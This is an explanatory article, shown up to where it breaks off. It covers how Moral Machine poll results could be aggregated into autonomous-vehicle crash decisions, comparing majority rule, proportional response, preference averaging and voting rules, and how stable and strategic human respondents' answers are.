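# Turning moral poll results into vehicle behaviour: majority rule, proportional response and user-selected ethics settings

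## What moral polls measure and what they leave undecided

The software in an autonomous vehicle (AV) has to contain some rule for distributing risk among people when a crash threatens. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have run moral polls on what that rule should be. These surveys ask many people which outcome an AV should choose in a dilemma, usually a crash in which every available manoeuvre kills somebody. The polls yield averages, but on almost every question some respondents want the opposite of what the average favours. A vehicle in such a crash can take only one course, so building a poll result into it requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. A fleet of AVs could follow the majority, follow each view in proportion to its support, or leave the choice to whoever uses the vehicle.

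### The Moral Machine experiment

The best-known moral poll is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several partner universities opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million choices made on the site up to December 2017 by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

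Each visitor saw a drawing of two possible outcomes of a crash that an AV could not avoid, and clicked on the preferable one. In one example, the brakes fail. If the vehicle stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal; if it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The group at risk in each outcome had one to five members, taken from a cast of twenty characters that included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a dog and a cat.

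A session had thirteen dilemmas. Twelve came in pairs, and each pair tested one attribute of the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness or social status. The thirteenth was entirely random. Every dilemma also varied three other attributes: which group would survive if the vehicle did nothing, whether one of the groups was riding in the vehicle, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Together, the nine attributes allowed about 26 million possible dilemmas.

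Because the attributes varied at random, the researchers could estimate the weight of each one separately. Their measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), is the probability that respondents spare characters with a given attribute minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else in the scene. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair list all nine AMCEs in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024).

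| Preference | AMCE |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over elderly | 0.49 |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

Only one group survives each dilemma, so a gap of 0.49 means that visitors spared the younger side in roughly three out of four dilemmas about age. A gap of 0.12 means that they spared the women about 56 times out of 100 when choosing between women and men. Even for the three strongest preferences, a fifth to a quarter of choices went the other way.

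Demographic differences explain little of the variation in answers. Almost half a million people filled in a questionnaire on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and Awad and colleagues found no characteristic that split them into groups with opposite preferences. For instance, both men and women tended to favour sparing women, although the tendency was stronger among women.

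Countries differed more. For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the researchers calculated how much weight respondents gave each attribute, then grouped countries with similar weights, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin American countries, together with France and some territories under French influence. Respondents in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Those in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. All three clusters shared a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for sparing people who obey the law.

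The Moral Machine's public website rescales each preference across 117 countries, so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, a 2026 paper on how robots treat people in different cultures, reprints some of these scores. It gives the preference for sparing more lives as 0.68 in the United States, 0.53 in Mexico, 0.21 in China and 0.00 in Japan. For sparing the young, the scores are 0.63 in the United States, 0.68 in Mexico, 0.10 in China and 0.28 in Japan. Japan's zero means that no other ranked country had a weaker preference for sparing more lives, not that its respondents were indifferent to numbers.

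### What the averages leave open

The visitors were self-selected, and most were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer. Reweighting the American answers to match census data left the direction and order of nearly all the effects unchanged. That is some reassurance about the results for the United States, but less about those for a country with 101 respondents.

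An AMCE describes a share of choices, not a share of people. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that it can point in the opposite direction from what most people want. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents always spare the young. The other 60 spare the larger group, or the old if the groups are equal in size. If the groups are equal in half of the dilemmas and the young group is larger in a quarter, those 60 respondents spare the young a quarter of the time. Overall, the young survive in 55% of choices (all of the 40, plus a quarter of the 60). The AMCE therefore favours the young, although 60% of respondents would spare the old if all else were equal. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* defends the AMCE as well defined because it gives an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share. The two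 points are compatible, but majority rule depends on how many people prefer each option, which the AMCE does not measure.

Respondents also could not refuse the comparison. Paulo and colleagues describe experiments in which Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added a third option, to treat both groups equally. With two options, 96.1% of respondents wanted AVs to save children over the elderly. With the third option, that figure fell to 22.2%, and 77.3% chose equal treatment. The wording had exaggerated the shift, since equal treatment was the only option that did not mention killing. After they corrected this in a second study, 38.8% still wanted to save the children and 61.1% preferred equal treatment. A much larger share, 81.6%, still preferred to save more lives.

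Awad and colleagues replied with data from a part of the website where visitors could correct the weights the software had inferred from their choices. The strong preferences, including the one for the young, remained strong after these corrections. Paulo and colleagues suspect that some visitors did not want to contradict answers they had just given. They also note that "equally" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the vehicle ignores personal features or that it picks a group at random. Someone who favours equal treatment may not accept a coin toss that saves the smaller group half the time.

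So the poll gives good evidence that most respondents would save more people rather than fewer, and less certain evidence about age. Neither finding settles how a vehicle should behave. One of the experiment's creators writes in Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass* that the preferences are "not meant to instruct" programmers or regulators, and that some of them, such as the preference for people of higher status, are troubling. People also disagree about whether polls should influence vehicle behaviour at all. But even someone who trusts the poll completely has to decide what a vehicle should do in a contested case, a dilemma in which groups of respondents prefer different outcomes.

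### Three ways to treat a 70/30 split

In a hypothetical dilemma, outcome A saves three elderly pedestrians and outcome B saves two children. Suppose that 70% of respondents prefer A, 30% prefer B, and a fleet of AVs meets 1,000 such cases over several years. The figures are invented, and the cases are identical to keep the arithmetic simple.

- Under majority rule, the vehicles take outcome A in all 1,000 cases.
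- Under proportional response, each view decides a share of the cases equal to its share of respondents, so the vehicles take A in about 700 cases and B in about 300.
- Under user choice, each vehicle follows the personal ethics setting (PES) that its user selected, so the totals depend on who is riding in the vehicles that meet the dilemma.

If users resembled the respondents and faced the dilemma equally often, user choice would also lead to a split of about 700 to 300. Unlike proportional response, however, user choice lets the person in the vehicle decide a particular case, and that person may have a stake in the outcome. The 70/30 split could also shift, because users can change their settings.

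Researchers have already built a working voting system from Moral Machine answers, so choosing an aggregation rule is a practical question. Four tests help compare the options.

Predictability is the simplest test. A rule passes if passengers, pedestrians and regulators can tell in advance what a vehicle will do in a given case. A fleet may be predictable in total but not case by case. For example, a regulator who knows that about 300 of 1,000 cases will end in B may be unable to tell how the next one will end.

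Moral legitimacy concerns whether people who live under a rule have good reason to accept it, especially those whose view lost. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) bases legitimacy on how well a decision represents and respects the input of the people it affects. It turns this into formal requirements, two of which are directly relevant to the 70/30 case. First, an option needs sufficient support, such as approval from at least half the population. Second, a cohesive minority needs the protection of a veto, so a group that makes up 30% of the population should be able to rule out the 30% of options it likes least.

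In a single dilemma that veto gives the minority no power, because each of the two outcomes is half of the options, which is more than the minority can block. This changes if society chooses one policy for all 1,000 cases, with anywhere from 0 to 1,000 A outcomes. Suppose that each group wants its own outcome as often as possible and disapproves of every policy it has the power to block. The 30% can then rule out every policy with more than 700 A outcomes, and the 70% can rule out every policy with fewer than 700, which leaves only the proportional split. The support requirement instead favours majority rule, since the 70% can satisfy it alone with A in every case. Legitimacy alone therefore does not decide between the two rules, and much depends on whether people judge one crash or the whole series.

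Coordination matters because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two AVs are about to collide, the best manoeuvre for each depends on what the other does, and two swerves that would each be sensible alone can steer both vehicles into the same place. An aggregation rule passes the coordination test if vehicles that follow it can anticipate one another.

The last test is whether a rule that looks fair still works when people act in their own interest. They might misreport their views in the poll to shift the result in their favour. An aggregation rule is called strategy-proof if nobody can gain by doing this. People might also avoid vehicles that would sacrifice them. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found signs of this in six online studies. Participants approved of AVs that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted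 other people to buy them, but for themselves they preferred an AV that always puts its passengers' safety first.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two terms for such situations. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all cooperated. Suppose two flatmates share a dirty kitchen, and each round of cleaning takes 3 points of effort from the cleaner and gives each flatmate 2 points of comfort. If both do a round, each gets 4 points of comfort for 3 of effort and ends up 1 point ahead. But whatever one flatmate does, the other saves 3 points and loses only 2 by not cleaning. So neither cleans, and both end up with 0. This is a Nash equilibrium because a flatmate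 who started cleaning alone would drop to −1, and a prisoner's dilemma because both would be better off if both cleaned. An agreement that somebody enforces usually helps.

### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

Nobody has a good figure for how often an AV will face a choice like those in the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues call the frequency "extremely hard to estimate" and note that human drivers offer little guidance, because those who die cannot report whether they faced a dilemma and survivors may never have noticed one. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes such cases as "perhaps exceedingly rare". *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) cites a review of manufacturers' reports that found no mention of trolley problems (the philosophers' name for such forced choices) but frequent discussion of ethically complex "edge cases".

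In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, whom the French car magazine presents as a former Waymo director, says that engineers design an AV so that it never ends up in a trolley problem and never reacts too late. That is a sound design goal but less reliable as a prediction, because a child can run out from behind a parked van too close for the car to stop in time. Awad and colleagues argue that however rarely such cases arise, people need to agree beforehand on how to resolve them.

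Ordinary driving gives a better reason to care about the aggregation rule. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, observes that an AV constantly makes small choices about its position in the lane, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the room it leaves a pedestrian. Each choice carries a slight risk of a crash, and software repeats it over millions of miles, so any imbalance in risk eventually produces an imbalance in actual crashes. In an example he takes from a patent, an AV in the middle lane has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, and it moves towards the small car to minimise total harm. Over time, without either group being asked, drivers of small cars have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer.

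To make such choices, the software multiplies how bad each possible event would be by its probability, then compares the totals for each manoeuvre. Goodall reproduces an example from a Google patent in which an AV is stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and the AV could change lanes for a better view. Being hit by a large truck has a magnitude of 5,000 and a probability of 0.01%, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. The numbers are only illustrations, but somebody had to decide that hitting the pedestrian counts as twenty times as bad as being hit by the truck. Goodall notes that such magnitudes can be adjusted to reflect society's preferences. A moral poll could therefore inform these weights without posing a trolley problem, though respondents would disagree about them too.

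The disagreement is easiest to see between passengers and everyone else. Behavioral Scientist describes two car models. Of the deaths connected with the first, 80% are cyclists and 20% are its passengers; for the second, the proportions are reversed. Buyers would probably favour the first. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that, to be fair, manufacturers must not systematically put their cars' occupants ahead of the people in other vehicles, whatever buyers want.

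Engineers now write such choices into motion planners, the software that picks a vehicle's path. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of different road users when it minimises risk. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier design that scores each possible path on criteria such as total risk, protection of the worst-off and equal treatment, with weights that follow regional guidelines. Lane position allows a compromise, unlike a forced choice between two deaths. Somebody must still decide how far to one side the vehicle should drive, and for whose benefit.

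## A voting system built on 1.3 million people's answers

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have made the fullest attempt so far to govern a vehicle's choices by something like majority rule. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes using public opinion in place of agreed ethical principles, because philosophers have argued for centuries without settling on any that an engineer could program. Software learns from people's answers how each of them judges dilemmas. When a vehicle meets a new dilemma, the software estimates how those people would vote on it. The vote is used only when no technical way of avoiding the crash remains and the law does not dictate an answer.

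### From clicks to a decision

The system works in four steps, and the first is to collect comparisons. The researchers used 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each, which is a smaller set than the one behind the results published in 2018. They described every outcome by 22 features. One records whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, one records whether they are crossing legally, and the other twenty count each type of character on the website. A 23rd feature gives the total size of the group.

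In the second step, software learns a preference vector for each voter, a list of weights saying how much that person cares about each feature. Noothigattu and colleagues use the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which goes back to psychological research of the 1920s. It assumes that a voter scores an outcome by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The voter's feeling about an outcome varies around that score along a bell curve, which is equally wide for every outcome. People therefore sometimes choose the outcome with the lower score, mostly when the two scores are close. If β is the voter's preference vector and X and Z are the feature lists of two outcomes, then

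P(voter chooses X over Z) = Φ(β · (X − Z))

The dot means "multiply feature by feature and add". Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

To find the weights, the software looks for the vector that makes the voter's actual answers as probable as possible. If the voter chose Xⱼ over Zⱼ in comparison j, it maximises the log-likelihood

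L(β) = Σⱼ log Φ(β · (Xⱼ − Zⱼ))

This function has no smaller peaks where a search could get stuck, so a computer can do the calculation quickly enough to repeat it for 1.3 million people.

In the third step, the software takes the mean of all the preference vectors. It does this long before any emergency, because consulting a million separate models during one would take too long. In the fourth step, the vehicle uses the averaged vector to score each available outcome and chooses the one with the highest score.

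This example reuses the earlier choice between saving three elderly pedestrians (A) and two children (B), with only three voters, two features and made-up weights for each life saved.

| Voter | Weight per elderly person | Weight per child | Score of A | Score of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Carla | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

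With the averaged weights, B scores 4 and A scores 3, so the vehicle saves the children. A majority vote, which counts only how many people are on each side, would have produced A, because Ana and Ben would both have saved the elderly pedestrians. Averaging also takes account of the size of each person's weights, and Carla's weight for children is large enough to override the other two voters.

In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the size of the difference reflects how predictable a voter is. Ana would choose A about 84% of the time, while Carla, with a difference of −5, would choose it about once in 3.5 million attempts. Someone who applies a rigid rule therefore gets larger weights than someone who hesitates, and has more influence on the average. That might be reasonable if Carla's −5 meant that she had five times as much at stake as Ana, but it is hard to see why rigidity should give a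 voter more influence.

Ideally, the researchers wanted a summary that reproduced the mix of rankings in the whole population, with each voter counting equally. They found no straightforward way to calculate one, so they instead looked for the vector whose scores come as close as possible to the mean of the voters' scores, and proved that the plain average is that vector.

### When there are more than two manoeuvres

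A vehicle may be able to do more than stay on course or swerve. With three or more options, majority rule can fail to give any answer. Suppose that an AV can brake in its lane, swerve left or swerve right, and that the public consists of three equally large groups with these rankings:

- brake, left, right
- left, right, brake
- right, brake, left

Two thirds of people prefer braking to swerving left, two thirds prefer left to right, and two thirds prefer right to braking. Whichever option the vehicle takes, two thirds of people prefer the same alternative. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle. A programmer could break the cycle by comparing the options in a fixed order, but then the order would determine the result. If the software compares braking with left first and then compares the winner with right, the vehicle swerves right. If it starts with left and right, the vehicle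 brakes.

Voting theorists have proposed many rules for elections with several options. Plurality picks the option that the most voters rank first. The Borda count gives each option points based on where each voter ranks it. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second earns 1 and last earns 0. Copeland's rule compares the options in pairs and picks the one that beats the most others by majority. In the cycle above, all three rules produce a three-way tie.

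In other cases they disagree. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) gives an example, shown below with eleven voters and our three manoeuvres.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | brake, left, right |
| 2 | left, brake, right |
| 3 | left, right, brake |
| 2 | right, brake, left |

Braking beats each of the other manoeuvres by six votes to five, so it wins under Copeland's rule. Swerving left wins under the Borda count, with 14 points to 12 for braking and 7 for swerving right. A designer who promises to "follow the voters" still has to choose between these rules, and that choice determines who gets hit.

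### Why the rules agree in the averaged model

Noothigattu and colleagues avoid having to choose between voting rules by proving Theorem 4.1. It shows that, in the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the option with the highest score wins or ties for first place under every voting rule that meets three conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never make a winning option lose because some voters ranked it higher. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and most other well-known rules meet these conditions.

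The proof compares rankings in pairs. If braking has a higher score than swerving left, each ranking that places braking above left is paired with the ranking that swaps the two and keeps everything else in place. The first ranking is at least as common as the second because the bell curves around the scores are equally wide. Every ranking in the model belongs to such a pair, and the one that favours left is never the more common of the two. A rule could elect left and reject braking only if it were biased towards left or counted support for braking against it, and the three conditions exclude both.

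The vehicle calculates one score for each option and chooses the highest, so it never needs to hold an election. Cycles cannot occur either, because if braking scores above going left and going left scores above going right, braking also scores above going right.

The theorem is correct, but it describes imaginary voters who all share the single averaged vector and differ only by chance, not the people who answered the poll. In our example, the averaged vector puts B ahead by 1 point, so about 84% of the imaginary voters choose B. If we instead draw votes from the separate models of Ana, Ben and Carla, A gets about 84% of Ana's votes, 84% of Ben's and 0% of Carla's, or 56% overall. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all elect B in the imaginary population and A in the actual one.

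The agreement between voting rules is therefore weak evidence that the system is morally legitimate. Fioravanti and colleagues see it more favourably, arguing that when many respected rules select the same option, a designer can cite the merits of all of them to justify the decision. That would be persuasive if the rules agreed when applied to the real voters' preferences. Here they agree because averaging has already removed the differences of opinion that would have led them to different options.

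### What happens when an option disappears

A second theorem concerns consistency. Noothigattu's group call a system stable if removing options that lost never changes the winner. They show why this matters with five options and two equally large groups of voters, one ranking them x, u, v, y, w and the other y, w, x, u, v. The Borda points from one voter in each group are:

| Option | All five options | Without u and v |
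|---|---|---|
| x | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| y | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| u | 3 + 1 = 4 | – |
| w | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| v | 2 + 0 = 2 | – |

Option x wins when all five options are available, but y wins when u and v are removed, although nobody has changed their mind about x or y. If the options were manoeuvres and a parked lorry blocked u and v, the vehicle would switch from x to y, and hit different people, because it had lost two manoeuvres it would not have used anyway. Copeland's rule switches in the same way.

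The theorem rules this out when either Borda or Copeland is applied to the Thurstone-Mosteller model. An option's score depends only on its own features, so blocking one manoeuvre does not change the scores of the others.

This makes the vehicle predictable, because anyone who has the averaged vector and a description of the scene can calculate in advance what it will do. An approaching AV with the same software could do the same calculation, which would help the two vehicles coordinate, provided that both perceive the scene alike.

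Fioravanti and colleagues extended both results. They showed that several well-known rules can select one option while rejecting another that a majority likes at least as much, but that this does not happen when the underlying model puts all options into a single consistent order. Several common probability distributions, including the bell curve, have this property. They left open whether people could gain by lying about their preferences.

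In *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Thapa, Griffith and Rathore used Moral Machine answers without averaging preference vectors. They calculated how strongly visitors preferred to save the larger group, and used the result to set the voting power of two ethical theories in a simulated trolley problem. Utilitarianism votes to minimise deaths, and deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, votes against steering into a bystander. In the basic version with one of their two voting methods, the simulated agent diverted the trolley whenever more than one person was on the track. Its behaviour was all or nothing, as under majority rule, even though the preference for larger groups was a matter of degree.

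### What the accuracy figures test

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on 20 computer-generated voters, whose true preference vectors they knew. They used ten features and gave each test dilemma five options. The learned vectors led to the same winner as the true ones in 84.3% of dilemmas after 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4% after 100.

The Moral Machine data have many features and few answers per voter, which makes accurate prediction harder, but they also have many voters, which makes it easier. When the researchers doubled the number of features to 20, accuracy after 30 comparisons fell to 74.6%, and real visitors gave only about 14 answers on 23 features. Doubling the number of voters to 40 raised accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3%, because individual errors partly cancel out. With 1.3 million voters, far more of the random error should disappear.

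However, a visitor's fourteen answers cannot determine 23 weights. Many different weight vectors will usually fit the answers perfectly, and doubling all the weights in such a vector makes those answers even more probable under the model. The published formula does not limit how large the weights can grow. Averaging gives more influence to people with large weights, but the size of the weights may depend more on the details of the software than on the person.

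The researchers acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few and point to two remedies. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) replaces the website's characters with more abstract features, such as "young" or "female", and treats individual preferences as variations on a common pattern. Everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights, which improved predictions on Moral Machine data. However, the model of someone who has answered few questions will resemble the average visitor, so it may understate that person's unusual views before the vote takes place.

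The other remedy is to ask fewer people more questions. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, on a system for deciding which organisations should receive donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees took part, and many answered up to 100 comparisons. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These participants knew the subject well, which is harder to arrange for a national poll on crashes.

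The main result from the real Moral Machine data is that the averaged vector selected the same winner as a simulated vote among visitors in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. To simulate the vote, the researchers repeatedly picked a visitor at random, drew a ranking from that visitor's model, and applied the Borda count to the collected rankings.

With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote. So averaging overruled a majority of the modelled voters in about one dilemma in 55, and some of those cases may be sampling error. Reassuringly, conflicts like the one between Carla and the other two appear to be rare in this population. But the figure combines easy and contested dilemmas. When 95% of people agree, almost any aggregation rule gives the same answer, so easy dilemmas raise the agreement rate without testing the difference between rules.

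Both sides of the comparison also used the same learned vectors. If those vectors misrepresented the visitors' preferences, the averaged vector and the Borda count would both have been wrong and could still have agreed 98.2% of the time. Noothigattu's group says it could not repeat its test of the learning step on the real data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in new dilemmas. The 98.2% therefore measures how little averaging distorts the models, and how well the models represent people remains an open question.

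### Whether people give the same answer twice

Learning a preference vector makes sense only if people's preferences are fairly stable. Researchers have tested this by asking people the same moral questions repeatedly, mostly about who should receive a donated kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose between pairs of fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and their details in a different order.

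In the larger of their two experiments, with 52 participants in the final analysis, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time in three easy cases, but only 86% to 88% of the time in three controversial ones. Only five participants never changed an answer. Boerstler and colleagues also cite a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, which is closer to the subject of vehicles. Between 8% and 20% of participants in that study switched sides.

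Changed answers alone do not refute the Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which people waver when two scores are close. In the kidney experiments, participants did change their answers most often when their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. A shift in the weights would be a bigger problem. Boerstler's group trained a separate model on each session and compared the predictions. Two linear models of the same person from different days agreed on 82.7% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 77.7% for models of two different people. For a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule, the figure was 89.3%, so much of the disagreement comes from training on only 60 answers.

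Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time on average. Their models differed more as the time between sessions increased, although the effect was modest. Some participants came to rely more on the features they considered most important, while others kept changing how much importance they gave to different features. The models' prediction error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one, depending on the type of model.

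How much this matters depends on the aggregation rule. If 60% of people prefer A and everyone gives the wrong answer 15% of the time, the poll shows 57% for A (85% of the 60, plus 15% of the other 40). Majority rule still produces A, but a vehicle that followed each view in proportion to its measured support would choose A too rarely. If A's supporters instead answer wrongly 20% of the time and B's supporters only 5%, the poll shows an exact tie, and slightly more error among A's supporters would make majority rule choose B. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out. That is plausible for random errors in a large poll, but the bias from one side making more errors than the other would remain however many people took part.

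A change in someone's answers is not always an error. A person who stops considering a feature in a later session may be tired, or may have decided after reflection that it is irrelevant. Keswani and colleagues point out that a list of choices does not show which explanation is right, so software cannot determine from the choices alone which of the person's views to follow.

### Whether people add up weights

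The system also assumes that moral judgement works like a weighted sum. If saving one child adds 2 points, saving two adds 4. Many people seem to reason differently. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues describe interviews with 20 members of the American public about kidney patients. Ten of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weight cannot express, and four changed their minds during the conversation. Some participants cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. A voter might likewise care whether a child is among the victims of a crash, but not whether there are one or two.

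Evidence from the Moral Machine suggests that simple sums leave something out. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) compared models derived from moral philosophy with neural networks, flexible programs that find patterns without being given a formula, on about 12.5 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) used a neural network to identify what an interpretable model was missing, then added features for combinations of circumstances, such as a car heading towards people who are crossing illegally when the alternative is to hit animals. The expanded model came close to the network, which predicted 76.8% of choices. Some of the remaining errors probably reflect disagreement between visitors. A weighted sum can work fairly well if someone supplies the right combinations, but each one adds another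 weight to learn from the same 14 answers.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose a model that follows people's reasoning more closely. It learns how a person simplifies each feature, for example by ignoring it or checking only whether it exceeds a threshold, and then combines the results. They report that it was at least as accurate as earlier models on kidney allocation decisions.

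Such a model would be difficult to fit into the voting system, because weights can be averaged but there is no obvious way to average "count the children" and "check whether there is a child". Noothigattu and colleagues accept that a richer account of preferences would need new methods for learning and summarising them. They also suggest replacing the single averaged vector with a few different ones, which would preserve some of the disagreement between voters. Their theorem would then no longer apply, so somebody would have to choose a voting rule.

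## What averaging does to minorities and to truthful answers

In the earlier example, Carla's large weights let her overrule Ana and Ben. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) removes that effect by giving every voter a preference vector of the same length, then calculates how often a minority gets its way. Even when everyone answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of contested cases than its share of the voters. When people misreport their preferences to influence the average, the minority can lose every contested case.

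### Less than a proportional share

The model has two groups. The minority makes up a share α of the respondents, which is less than half, and the majority makes up the rest. All members of a group have the same preference vector, and they report it directly instead of answering dilemmas. The vehicle then follows the weighted average:

average = (1 − α) × majority vector + α × minority vector

Only the direction of this average matters, because doubling every weight would leave the highest-scoring option unchanged.

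The angle between the two groups' vectors shows how much the groups disagree. At 0° they would agree on every dilemma, and at 180° they would disagree on every one. If the majority cares only about saving more lives and the minority only about sparing pedestrians who cross legally, their vectors are 90° apart, because neither group gives any weight to the feature the other cares about.

Between these extremes, the share of dilemmas on which two groups disagree grows with the angle between their vectors. Subtracting the second outcome's feature list from the first's gives a difference vector, and a group prefers the first outcome if this vector points within 90° of the group's own. Feffer and colleagues assume that difference vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. The groups then disagree in a share of dilemmas equal to their angle divided by 180°, so groups that are 90° apart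 disagree half the time.

The average lies between the two groups' vectors, so whenever it goes against the majority, it agrees with the minority. The minority's share of contested cases is therefore

(angle between average and majority) ÷ (angle between minority and majority)

With α = 0.3 and groups 90° apart, the average gives a weight of 0.7 to lives and 0.3 to legal crossing. This puts it 23.2° from the majority's vector, about 26% of the way to the minority's, compared with a proportional share of 30%. The table shows the same calculation for other angles.

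| Angle between groups | Share of dilemmas that are contested | Angle between average and majority | Contested cases won by the 30% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4.3% |

The shortfall arises because the average lies on a straight line between the two vectors, while disagreement is measured by the angle between them. If the vectors are drawn as arrows from the centre of a circle to its edge, the average lies 30% of the way along the line from the majority's tip to the minority's. When the arrows are close together, this line almost follows the edge of the circle, so the average turns nearly 30% of the way towards the minority. When they are far apart, the line passes close to the centre, and most of the turn happens around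 its midpoint, which the average does not reach.

The minority wins a contested case only when the gap between its scores for the two outcomes is more than about 2.3 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) the majority's gap. This is a reasonable defence of averaging, since the minority prevails when the choice matters much more to it than to the majority. But a vehicle with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same dilemma every time, so if a fleet met 1,000 identical cases, as in the first section, one side would win all 1,000.

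Whether 26% is too little depends on what it is compared with. Majority rule would give the minority nothing in this model, so averaging honest answers gives it more. The result is close to a proportional share at 90° and close to majority rule at 170°. Averaging therefore serves minorities best when they differ little from the majority and so need the least protection.

There is some evidence of a similar tilt in real answers. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes a small experiment with Moral Machine data in which a single model trained on everyone's pooled answers performed much like a voting rule that favours the most popular options. Pooling answers differs from averaging separate vectors, but both reduce a divided population to one set of weights.

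### How the majority can win everything

Feffer and colleagues next let each group report any vector of length one. Each group wants the average to point as closely as possible in the direction of its true preferences.

In our example, the majority can cancel the minority's influence by pretending to favour jaywalkers. It reports a weight of 0.90 for lives and −0.43 for legal crossing. The minority's honest report adds 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to the weight for legal crossing, and the majority's report subtracts 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.3. The average then gives legal crossing no weight, and the minority's share of contested cases falls from 26% to zero.

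The majority can do this whatever the minority reports. If the minority's contribution is drawn as an arrow of length 0.3, the majority adds an arrow of length 0.7 to its tip, in any direction it chooses. The possible end points form a circle of radius 0.7 around that tip. The starting point lies inside the circle because 0.3 is less than 0.7, so a line from the starting point in any direction crosses the circle. By choosing to end at that crossing, the majority can make the combined arrow point in any direction.

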